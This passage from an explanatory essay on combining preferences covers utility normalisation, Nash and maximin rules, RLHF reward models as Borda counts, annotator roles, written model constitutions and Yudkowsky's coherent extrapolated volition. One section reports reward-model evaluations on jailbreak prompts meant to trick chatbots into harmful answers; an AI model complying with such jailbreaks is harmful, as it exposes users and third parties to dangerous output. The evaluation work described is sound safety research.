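where $m$ is the number of options and $\bar u_i$ is the person's average utility. The ten have a standard deviation of about 0.41 and the eleven about 0.46, because the car park sits exactly in the middle for the ten and close to the bottom for the eleven. Dividing by the smaller number leaves each of the ten counting about 1.13 times as much as each of the eleven. That is enough for ten people to outweigh eleven, and the orchard wins by 24.5 to 23.9.

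Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend this scale as the one that gives everyone an equal say. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no effect on the result, so we might measure a person's say by their distance from indifference. If we treat the utilities for orchard, playground and car park as coordinates, each of the ten is at (1, 0, 0.5). The nearest point of indifference is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), about 0.71 away. For each of the eleven, the nearest such point is (0.35, 0.35, 0.35), about 0.80 away. These distances are proportional to the standard deviations, so equalizing them also equalizes the variances. The argument relies on straight-line distance. If distance is instead the largest gap on any single coordinate, the same reasoning leads back to equal range.

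Their other argument comes from the theory of voting power. They ask how much a person would expect to gain from slightly more weight, before anyone knows how the rest of the group will divide. This gain depends on how likely the extra weight is to tip the decision and on how much the person cares about the difference it makes. Of the scales they study, only equal variance makes this gain the same for everyone. Someone who thought only the chance of tipping the decision mattered would instead equalise the average gap between two options picked at random.

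If the council then forbids car parks, every neighbour is left with one option at 1 and one at 0. The car park was a distant last and nobody has changed their mind, but all the standard deviations are now 0.5, so each person's favourite is worth 2 and the playground now beats the orchard by 22 to 20. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Equal range avoids the problem here only because the car park was nobody's best or worst option. It failed in the same way when the three friends lost their flights to Amsterdam.

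Listing an option twice can have the same effect. If the neighbours consider two orchard designs that nobody can tell apart, the playground wins by 25.8 to 24.1, so proposing the orchard twice makes its supporters lose. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a forum post that checks five scales against four such tests, finds that only equal range passes them all.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would calculate the variance over every option the agent might ever face, weighted by how probable each one was before any evidence came in. One reason is that setting a new scale for every decision can lead to cycles. With only two options, both equal range and equal variance reduce to majority voting, which produced a cycle for Ruth, Sam and Tom. The other reason is that a fixed scale lets a person have more at stake in some decisions than in others. The drawback is that somebody has to list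 all the possible options and say how likely each one was. People disagree about probabilities, but the reply is that any group with conflicting beliefs needs an agreed set of probabilities anyway.

Exaggeration works less well under equal variance. If the ten report 1 for the car park, their variance goes up, their scaled utilities shrink, and they lose the orchard that honesty would have won them. But the eleven can gain by pretending their preferences are less extreme. If they report 0.5 for the car park, their variance falls and the playground wins. Demski reports that equal variance gives people no reason to lie as long as everyone agrees on how likely outcomes are, but that the voting theorist Jameson Quinn warned strongly against relying on this in practice.

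In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Stuart Armstrong tries to avoid counting options. He imagines that a member drawn at random gets to choose, then scales each member's utilities so that the gap between what they would expect from this draw and the best they could get is 1. Banning the car park or listing the orchard twice makes no difference. But the eleven are more likely to get their way in the draw, so their gap is smaller and the method stretches it more. The playground wins by 23.1 to 19.1, a bigger margin than in the headcount. Armstrong acknowledges that large groups seem to get a double boost.

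### Equal budgets

Utility monsters also get nowhere in Yudkowsky's imagined auction, where everyone has the same budget and wanting something desperately doesn't bring in any more money. If $b_i(x)$ is what person *i* pays for option *x*, with payments against it counting as negative, one simple version is

$$W(x) = \sum_i b_i(x), \qquad \sum_x |b_i(x)| = 1.$$

For a single decision this is little more than a majority vote, and the eleven win. The result can change when the same money has to cover several decisions. Suppose there is a second plot that the ten hardly care about. If they each spend 0.8 on the first plot while the eleven split their money evenly between the two, the orchard wins by 8 to 5.5. The bids show which decisions matter most to each person, and nobody has to compare one person with another.

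Researchers in computational social choice often use a related convention in which each person's utilities add up to 1. Aziz likens this to giving each voter one vote to spread over the options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object to scales of this type because they treat liking and disliking differently. With ten options, someone who likes only one can give it the whole 1, but someone who dislikes only one has to spread the 1 over the other nine, which puts the disliked option only 1/9 behind each of them. Letting people pay against an option, as in Yudkowsky's auction, removes the difference.

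The main objection to equal budgets is that they don't help everyone equally, since a person with many urgent needs has to spread the same budget more thinly than a person with one. Another problem is how to set prices. In the discussion of *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, Yudkowsky imagined sharing the gains from a deal with a machine that wants only paperclips. He would refuse an arrangement that gave the machine a star's worth of paperclips for every small flourishing being he gained, even if the deal left him better off overall. He suggested pricing each side's gains by the amount of matter they use. A commenter couldn't see what this ruled out, since one can also add the machine's utility with a tiny weight.

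### Multiplying the gains

John Nash's work on bargaining suggests multiplying people's gains instead of adding them:

$$W(x) = \prod_i \big(u_i(x) - u_i(o)\big),$$

where *o* is a starting point from which everyone's gains count. The attraction is that units stop mattering. If one neighbour multiplies all their numbers by 100, every option's product becomes 100 times larger and the order stays the same. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, proved that this is the only social welfare function to meet their list of criteria, on the assumption that the starting point is among the worst states for everybody. Spliddit, a website that helps people divide goods, uses a method based on the product.

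The table lists each neighbour's gain over their least favourite option. The orchard and the playground each leave somebody with 0, which makes their products 0, so the car park wins with a very small score.

That result depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose the alternative to a deal is a rubbish tip, and everyone places the tip as far below their worst option as that option is below their best. Measured from the tip, every utility rises by 1. The orchard now scores 2¹⁰, or 1,024, the playground 2¹¹, or 2,048, and the car park about 99. So the product rule avoids the choice of units but requires a choice of zero. In a negotiation, the natural zero is what each side gets if talks fail, but a planner acting for a whole population may have no such point.

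In *Bentham or Nash?*, Ng (1981) objects that a tiny change for someone who is very badly off can outweigh enormous changes for other people. With the original zero points, lowering one neighbour's utility from 0.05 to 0.0005 divides the product of utilities for the car park by 100, and doubling the utility of six others would not make up for it.

Lotteries change the outcome again. If the orchard gets probability *p* and the playground the rest, the product of expected utilities is $p^{10}(1-p)^{11}$. This is highest at *p* = 10/21, where it is about a hundred billion times the car park's score, so the rule no longer selects the car park. Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, finds the same pattern when people share a radio and each likes one station. The product rule gives each station airtime in proportion to its number of fans, while the sum gives all the airtime to the most popular station.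 The neighbours' lottery beats the car park only if the rule multiplies expected utilities. After the draw, somebody has utility 0, which makes the product 0, so a designer who averages the products of the final outcomes will still build the car park.

### The worst-off person first

The rule known as *maximin* ranks each option by the utility of whoever does worst under it:

$$W(x) = \min_i u_i(x).$$

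It sacrifices nobody for a larger total. It also requires comparing only people's levels of utility, not their gains and losses. If we treat the table's zeros as equally bad for everyone, the car park wins because it gives every neighbour at least 0.05. If the council then forbids car parks, the orchard and the playground tie at 0. A refinement called *leximin* breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst-off person under each option, then the third, and so on. It picks the playground, which leaves ten people at 0 instead of eleven.

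The objection is that this can impose large losses on everyone else. The car park would still win if the eleven valued it at a millionth, even though the ten would give up half of what they wanted for the eleven to gain almost nothing. The incentives are also the reverse of the raw sum's. Aziz notes that without a standard scale, maximin favours whoever has the smallest numbers, so people benefit from understating how well off they are. If the designer allows lotteries and judges them by expected utility, a fair coin toss between the orchard and the playground gives everyone 0.5 and beats the car park.

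Moulin shows that the sum, the product and leximin all belong to one family. Suppose that people whom a choice doesn't affect have no influence on it, that multiplying everyone's utilities by the same factor changes nothing, and that narrowing a gap between two people without changing their total never makes things worse. For rules that treat everyone alike and respond smoothly to small changes, this leaves

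$$\sum_i u_i^{\,p}\ \ (0 < p \le 1), \qquad \sum_i \log u_i, \qquad -\sum_i u_i^{-q}\ \ (q > 0).$$

The sum is the case *p* = 1. Adding the logarithms ranks options as the product does, and as *q* grows the ranking approaches leximin. Moving along the family from the sum towards leximin gives increasing priority to people with low utilities. Among the neighbours, the playground wins from *p* = 1 down to about 0.39, and the car park wins below that.

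### Intensity, need and fairness

Moulin's discussion of the radio suggests that the right rule in this family depends on what the utilities stand for. If the stations play different kinds of music, airtime in proportion to the number of fans seems fair. If each station carries news from a different town and the listeners are all far from home, equal time for each looks better, because the numbers now measure a need. If the stations are replaced by sinking boats and a rescuer can reach only one, most people would send help to the fullest boat, which maximizes the sum of utilities. The numbers are the same in all three cases, so any rule that uses only the numbers must give the same answer in each.

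The choice between scales involves similar moral judgments. Under equal variance, the eleven neighbours lose influence because they feel strongly about two comparisons, playground against orchard and playground against car park, while the ten feel that strongly about only one. One could argue that this is fair because nobody should have a large say in everything, or that it is absurd because nobody was going to build the car park. Equal range avoids this penalty, but it assumes that the difference between best and worst matters equally to everyone. A designer who picks either convention because it looks neutral is still deciding how much intensity should count.

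### When there is plenty to share

How much the choice of scale matters depends on how far people's wishes conflict. Suppose the plot is twice as large, with room for both an orchard and a playground, each only slightly smaller, and every neighbour values this plan at 0.95. The plan wins whether the designer adds the utilities on any of the scales above, multiplies them or compares plans by the worst-off person's utility. With adding, it would still win even if each of the ten counted 20 times as much as each of the eleven, or if each of the eleven counted 17 times as much as each of the ten. A group with plenty to share might reasonably pick any sensible scale.

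Two results give this defence some support. Aziz proves a guarantee that needs no comparison between people: if an option achieves 80% of the highest possible total on a normalised scale, no other option would give everyone more than 1.25 times as much utility, however we stretch each person's numbers. Maximising the total on a badly chosen scale can therefore favour the wrong people, but it cannot select an option when another would be better for everyone. Pivato (2013) shows in *Statistical utilitarianism* that in large populations with certain statistical regularities, very rough information about utilities, and about how they compare between people, is often enough to find the best option or one close to it. Errors can cancel out over many people if they are unrelated to what those people want. They could not cancel among the neighbours, because everyone who wanted the orchard had the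 same pattern of utilities, so scaling to equal variance boosted all ten together.

The larger plot settled the neighbours' dispute because each of them only wanted something nearby to enjoy. But some people's wishes concern the whole world. A person who thinks it wrong to fence off land will object to the orchard however big the plot is. No way of sharing the planet gives 0.95 both to someone who wants every wild place left alone and to someone who wants all of it farmed. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible will always have a use for more resources. Among people like these, the scale still matters even with extra wealth.

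It can also be hard to give such people a stable weight, as a commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out. A neighbour might want as many happy lives as possible and think there is a 99% chance that the universe has room for one billion and a 1% chance that it has room for a thousand billion. Setting the expected range to 1 means dividing this neighbour's utilities, counted in billions of lives, by 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99. If the universe turns out to be large, their range becomes about 91 and they are a utility monster. If it is small, their range is about 0.09 and they hardly count. Armstrong considered setting the scale separately for each possible size, but noticed that this gives the neighbour's view less weight in large universes, where the neighbour has the most at stake.

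Harsanyi's proposal to leave out people's wishes about remote parts of the universe would remove some of these conflicts by discarding what some people care about most. A person who wants no animal anywhere to suffer, for example, is unlikely to accept that as a technical adjustment.

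## The aggregation rule inside present-day training of language models

Companies that train chatbots on people's judgments already use a fixed rule to combine preferences, in the form of a statistical technique. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further on human opinions about which answers are better, most often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people giving these opinions, called annotators, often disagree, and the training combines their conflicting opinions into a single score for each answer.

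### From comparisons to a score

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual procedure:

1. An annotator sees a prompt and two possible answers, and picks the better one.
2. The developer pools the choices of many annotators.
3. The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to give each answer a number, so that the numbers predict the annotators' choices.
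4. The developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it behaved before.

The third step normally relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(y)$ is the score of answer *y*, the chance that an annotator prefers *y* to *z* is

$$P(y \succ z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than another wins 73% of the time, and one that scores three points higher wins 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

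This is a sensible way to estimate a single opinion that people report with occasional slips. It treats a 60–40 split between two answers as noise around that opinion. If the two groups want different things, there is no shared opinion to estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference", and that direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same problem.

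### Why the score is a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, the points system the three friends could have used for their holiday. They define an answer's Borda count as its average chance of beating another answer, which gives the same order as the points.

The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, nudging one answer's score up or down cannot improve the predictions. For that to be true, the share of comparisons that the formula predicts the answer will win must equal the share it really wins:

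$$\operatorname{average}_z \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}} = \operatorname{average}_z P(y \succ z).$$

The left side rises with $r(y)$, so an answer that wins a larger share must have a higher score. The equation goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what it implies when annotators have different preferences.

Suppose a hundred annotators compare three answers. Sixty of them rank the answers A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A.

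| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for each of the sixty | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Utility for each of the forty | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Majority contests won | **2** | 1 | 0 |
| Borda points | 120 | **140** | 40 |
| Fitted reward score (A set to 0) | 0 | **0.31** | −1.24 |
| Sum of utilities | **60** | 52 | 36 |

Annotators prefer A to B and A to C by 60 to 40, but the reward model gives B the highest score. The fitted scores imply that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do. This error arises because all hundred annotators prefer B to C, which raises B's score, and the model uses the same score when comparing B with A.

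Adding the utilities picks A, by 60 to 52. But if the sixty valued B at 0.9 instead of 0.2, B would win by 94 to 60, even though every annotator would still make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such choices, even with unlimited data. The comparisons leave out how much people care, which is the same difficulty that Arrow's conditions created for rankings.

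Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm this can do with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A minority may need the information to afford college. Most comparisons favour answers that leave the grant out, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Adding up users' utilities would protect the students who need the grant, but the researchers warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

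The theorem describes an idealised case, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score. In that case, the Borda order matches the order of average utilities if people's disagreements add independent random amounts to the value of each answer, and these amounts follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant case does not meet this condition because the disagreement is concentrated on one kind of answer.

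### Small choices that change the winner

Before training, many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers and discard the size of the majority. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, this step alone changes the winner from B to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF also follows majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison, though one person's choice is weak evidence of what most people in a population prefer.

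Paraphrases can also change the winner. Suppose the developer adds a slightly clumsier version of A, which all hundred annotators rank just below the original. With four answers to rank, A now gets 220 points and B gets 180, so A wins. Language models often produce near-duplicates, and how many enter the data depends largely on how the developer samples answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others. Someone must define how similar two answers are, and different definitions can give different weights.

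The sixty could also make A win by lying. If they all claimed to prefer C to B, A would get 120 points, C 100 and B 80.

The same kind of averaging happens when annotators follow different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless answer in the other half. They tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, and one trained only on the harmlessness half did so 3.7% of the time. A model trained on both halves did so 25.1% of the time.

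They then trained a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range reduced the figure to 13.4%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. Recording the disagreement let the developer decide how cautiously to treat it, which a single averaged score does not allow.

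### Choosing the rule openly

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer and colleagues called on developers to use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it. Other researchers began testing existing methods against the theory's standard conditions.

Borda's rule satisfies the Pareto condition: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer always ranks higher. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, showed that practical reward models can violate even this condition. A reward model has to score answers that no annotator has seen, so it calculates scores from features that many answers share. Suppose, as an extreme case, that it could use only an answer's length. If annotators usually like longer answers, it will learn to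 reward length, and a long answer will outscore a short one even when everyone prefers the short one.

In that example, the model is too crude to represent what people want. Ge and colleagues' result is stronger because it holds even when the features are rich enough to reproduce each annotator's ranking exactly. They studied reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and proved that the standard method of fitting the scores, along with a broad family of similar methods, can rank two answers in the opposite order to the one every annotator prefers. The fit has to use one set of weights for all the comparisons, and it may reverse a pair that everyone agrees on to match the others better.

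The same methods also violate a majority condition. It requires the reward model to rank answers as the majority does whenever the majority's preferences on each pair of answers form a ranking that the model can represent. Borda's rule already violates this condition in the example, where the majority ranking is A, B, C.

Switching to majority votes doesn't solve the problem either. Ge and colleagues proved that with reward models of this type, any rule that uses only the majority's preference on each pair must sometimes override a unanimous preference. They designed a rule that satisfies both conditions by adding a separate requirement to respect unanimous preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) introduces a practical algorithm that violates the two conditions less often than the standard fit, on both synthetic and real data. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*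 (2026) trains a separate reward model for each annotator and then combines the results with an explicit voting rule.

### How far the result can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage in average utility. They describe the reward model as the utility function of a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain the pooled choices, and ask how well optimizing for this user serves the real ones. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

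They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with β times their utilities as the scores. People choose their preferred answer more reliably when β is higher. At β = 5, someone picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time, and picks the better of two answers that differ by 0.2 about 73% of the time.

Suppose that a fifth of the population values one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining four fifths value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Against any other answer, the special one wins with probability

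$$0.2 \times 0.993 + 0.8 \times 0.378 \approx 0.50.$$

The other answers also split evenly against one another, so if each person makes only one comparison, the data look like a series of coin tosses. The special answer's average utility is 2.5 times that of the others (0.2 versus 0.08), but no method can identify it from these data. With many answers to choose from, the developer will probably pick one of the others.

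In general, Gölz and colleagues show that when each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. For RLHF without a limit on drift from the original model, the worst case is higher. It grows at least in proportion to β, and at most in proportion to β². With a limit on drift, it can grow exponentially. The fitted scores are least accurate for pairs that annotators rarely compare, and the limit may leave the language model with little choice except between two such answers.

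An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible worst case in all these settings. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average in head-to-head comparisons, without using scores. In the example with the hundred annotators, it always gives answer A. For Ruth, Sam and Tom, whose majority votes formed a cycle, it would choose each city with probability one third.

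This method would still choose A if the sixty valued B at 0.9, even though B's total would be 94 and A's only 60. Gölz and colleagues' figures are worst cases, so they don't show how much utility a typical chatbot loses. They also depend on the assumption that everyone's utilities are already on a common scale.

Developers can recover some of what the comparisons leave out by asking better questions. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population, and that a developer could then maximise the product of utilities or any other social welfare function. Response times also give some information about how strongly people feel.

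### Whose judgment the annotators represent

A better voting rule would still leave open whether annotators' votes should decide the matter. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish *social aggregation*, which combines the choices of different people, from *moral aggregation*, which combines the considerations that bear on a decision. (This is Kevin Baum, who builds on Seth Baum's critique of basing an AI's ethics on social choice.)

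One example is a system that has to decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. The photograph shows a naked child, but it is in the public domain and is an important historical document. If the system counts the considerations in favour of each option, keeping the post wins two to one. If a single objection is enough to rule out an option, the system can neither keep the post nor remove it.

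If a company asks a thousand people what to do instead of choosing between these methods itself, each person has to weigh the same considerations, by a method the company never sees. The company also still has to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the replies. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that social aggregation moves the moral choices somewhere else, often where they are harder to see. In training, for example, taking a majority vote on each pair decided whether A or B won, even though it looks like tidying the data.

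Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, adds that annotators are not always there to express their own preferences. Coyne describes three roles they might have:

- *Extension*: annotators apply the designers' views to cases that the designers have no time to judge. The designers can overrule them, and can reasonably treat disagreement as error.
- *Evidence*: annotators help to establish a fact, such as whether an answer is true or whether a community would find it offensive. For the first, a majority verdict may be enough. For the second, the split itself is the information the developer wants.
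- *Authority*: annotators decide on behalf of the public, which requires a random or representative sample and a fair way of settling disagreements.

The comparison with an election fits the third role best. If a company hires people to apply its own policy, a Borda count of their answers estimates what the company wants, and it matters much less that the count ignores how strongly annotators feel. It becomes a problem when the company then presents the result as what people in general prefer.

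### Written principles

Developers shape a model with written descriptions of how it should behave, as well as with annotators' choices. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* calls itself the final authority on the company's vision for its Claude models. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document to produce training data and rank responses, so some of the rankings a model learns from depend on a written text. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose changes and that a group drawn from many departments approves them. It also argues that greater intelligence alone would not tell a model which trade-offs between values to make.

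This reply limits how much the Borda result can explain. A model may refuse a request because of a written rule, whatever the average annotator would have preferred. But both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe, and human comparisons still influence the models. OpenAI researchers wrote in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) that reward models trained on millions of human judgments "quietly shape" what the company's models learn.

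Someone also has to choose the written principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) gathered the public's views through Polis, an online platform for deliberation, and trained a language model on a constitution based on them. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each prompt in a series on sensitive subjects. Their preferences agreed about 80% of the time with those of an AI model that ranked the same answers by the Model Spec. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI made the final decisions, adopting some of the changes that these disagreements suggested, postponing others and rejecting the rest.

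For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) also asked the same participants to rate criteria for what an answer should do or avoid, on a scale from −10 to 10. These ratings record how much people care, with the same maximum for everyone. The researchers published a short list of up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt, and they warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants. To check their scores against the crowd's overall ranking, they averaged each answer's position in people's individual rankings, which is again a Borda count. They note that other ways of combining the ratings would produce different scores.

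OpenAI also acknowledges that the study's participants judged each case in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and that future studies should give people more context and time to deliberate. The study therefore recorded first reactions, which may differ from what people would want after thinking through the trade-offs.

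## Yudkowsky's proposal to let extrapolated humanity choose the rule

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is a plan for acting on people's extrapolated wishes instead of their first reactions, and for letting the extrapolated people decide how to combine those wishes. The plan is meant for a superintelligence powerful enough to reshape the world. Yudkowsky set aside the engineering problem of making such a machine pursue any chosen goal, and asked which goal to give it. He first published the essay on a wiki as "Collective Volition", the title he used when he announced it in Foresight Institute's *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004).

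Yudkowsky first distinguishes a person's decision from their *volition*. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. His decision is box A, but his volition is box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. So far this matches Harsanyi's informed preferences. But Yudkowsky also wants to know what Fred would say about moral questions he has never thought of, such as how to program a superintelligence. Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, would need years of education to answer, and he might not recognise the person he had become by the end.

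### From a model of each mind to a volition

Nobody's volition is on display, so the AI has to work it out. Yudkowsky calls the procedure for doing this a *dynamic*. It starts with a model of each person's mind, detailed enough to predict how that person's opinions would change under certain improvements. The AI is trying to approximate what would happen if someone put new knowledge into your head, had you think for a year, and asked for your views again after you had spent fifty years growing up. Yudkowsky describes the improvements in four phrases:

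- *Knew more*: the AI corrects false beliefs, such as Fred's belief about the diamond.
- *Thought faster*: the AI gives the person more time and more mental power. Someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought prefer a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear.
- *Were more the people we wished we were*: the AI takes account of how people would like to change. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The model of his mind shows that he really hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that with less hatred he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.
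- *Had grown up farther together*: the AI models people talking to and influencing one another, because nobody grows up making all their decisions alone in a padded cell.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) group the proposal with philosophical theories in which what is good for people depends on what they would want under ideal conditions. They support the general approach but think the phrase about growing up together is especially vulnerable to objections. One difficulty is that a group's conclusions can depend on who talks to whom, and in what order. Yudkowsky partly answers this by saying that people could reject some influences, so the AI would not have to model them all watching the most addictive television show.

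The same principle applies to Fred's desires. Before counting one, the AI asks whether Fred would want it counted. This could easily become circular, because asking what a wiser Fred would consider wisdom requires a definition of "wiser". Yudkowsky's solution is to work in stages. The AI asks what Fred would mean by wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, improves its model of Fred by that standard, and then asks again.

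How much the AI should trust the result depends on three measures, which Yudkowsky admits are makeshift:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the volition is. If the AI can say only that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, your volition about the banana is spread out.
- *Muddle* is how far the volition contradicts itself. You might not want a banana if you had one, but complain if you didn't.
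- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to you as you are now. Fred would accept box B as soon as he heard where the diamond was, so the distance is short. Sparing Steve is a medium-distance volition, which Fred might accept only after long argument. A long-distance volition would simply baffle him.

Extrapolating further always risks adding distance, but it can either increase or reduce spread. It reduces spread if, for example, someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City would predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. It increases spread if the person hasn't decided what kind of person to become, because that also makes them unpredictable in thousands of smaller matters.

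Yudkowsky thinks a whole population may be easier to predict than one person, so the models need not predict every individual correctly. For example, the AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposal. He wants to avoid models so detailed that they are conscious, and concedes that this restriction could bias the extrapolation or prevent it from starting.

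### The first account of how volitions combine

Yudkowsky's first account of how to combine everyone's volitions relies on *coherence*, which means strong agreement between many people whose volitions are clear and predictable, without strong opposition. Coherence increases when more people agree, or when those who agree feel more strongly or hold a more settled philosophy. It decreases when more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. The AI acts only where it finds enough coherence, leaves options open where people's choices are still unpredictable, and shuts down safely if people's volitions as a whole are too chaotic to interpret.

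In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a minor, muddled one held by 60%, which could not happen in a majority vote. He gives no formula, but we can illustrate the idea by multiplying each group's share of the population by scores for the strength and clarity of its preference.

| | Share of population | Strength (0 to 10) | Clarity (0 to 1) | Product |
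|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, muddled wish | 60 | 2 | 0.4 | 48 |
| Strong, clear wish against it | 10 | 6 | 0.9 | **54** |

The smaller group narrowly wins, but it would have lost 27 to 48 if we had measured its members' strength of feeling as 3 instead of 6. The comparison therefore depends on putting different people's feelings on one scale, just as adding utilities does, and Yudkowsky doesn't explain where the scale comes from.

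Yudkowsky also makes it easier to block outcomes than to bring them about. The AI needs less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one, and distance, muddle and spread weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we could not understand. He thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake today, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

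This caution is sensible when the predictions are unreliable, but it can conflict with the Pareto condition. If Ruth, Sam and Tom each blocked the city they like least, they would have to stay at home, even if all three would rather visit any of the cities. A rule that makes blocking easy needs a way to detect when the combined vetoes have left everyone worse off.

### The initial dynamic and its replacement

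Two days after writing this account, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused two different things, and he added a correction to the paper without removing the original rules. One was a description of a world people might like to live in, with an AI that keeps weighing up their volitions. The other was a procedure for asking people what they want to have instead. He calls this procedure the *initial dynamic*, and it works in three steps:

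1. The programmers write a procedure that is good enough to answer very complicated questions about what people would decide.
2. The AI uses it to find out what procedure extrapolated humanity would want in its place.
3. The AI replaces the first procedure with the answer, which might be a better way of extrapolating volitions, a legislature, a constitution, or something that isn't an AI at all.

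Extrapolated humanity can then choose whether to adopt the rules about coherence and influence, and the programmers should include them at the start only if they don't get in the way of a better procedure. Yudkowsky's main worry is inertia. Suppose the programmers require 90% agreement for every change, including changes to the 90% requirement. If 85% of extrapolated humanity would prefer a different threshold, they can't get it. Requiring compromise on everything causes the same problem, because people would also have to compromise on whether to drop that requirement. Yudkowsky would therefore require compromise over ordinary rules but let a side that wins strongly enough rewrite the rules for making rules.

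Yudkowsky has other reasons for leaving out anything optional. Every addition makes the program more complicated and might be a mistake, and some are harder to remove later than to add. A decent initial dynamic could also determine which additions people wanted.

After this change, CEV is a fully derived rule, since even the first way of combining volitions is provisional. But the AI still has to turn billions of opinions about the best procedure into a single answer. Yudkowsky mentions a majority of extrapolated volitions and the "sufficiently strong win", but gives no number for either. Whatever method the programmers write for this step is a fixed rule, at least for the first round.

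A few weeks later, in the mailing-list message *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing* (2004), Yudkowsky distinguished asking what extrapolated humanity would want from asking what it would *decide*. People don't behave like expected utility maximisers, so he thought it would be a mistake to give a machine their utility functions to satisfy. He thought the AI should instead try to approximate the decisions extrapolated humanity would make, including decisions about whether to maximise anything. Harsanyi's theorem might then not apply, because the group could decide not to follow expected utility theory.

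### Why the programmers should not choose

Yudkowsky argues that the people who program the first superintelligence will have no special wisdom or moral standing, and so deserve no larger vote than anyone else. To show how they might act on this, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to fear that they are mistaken, and who ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew building the same machine. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would never do it. They need advice that he could accept and could equally well give to them. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell the American to trust an extrapolated version of himself over his present self, and to include everyone in the world, since they could not persuade him to include only Muslims. Yudkowsky follows the same advice in his own proposal.

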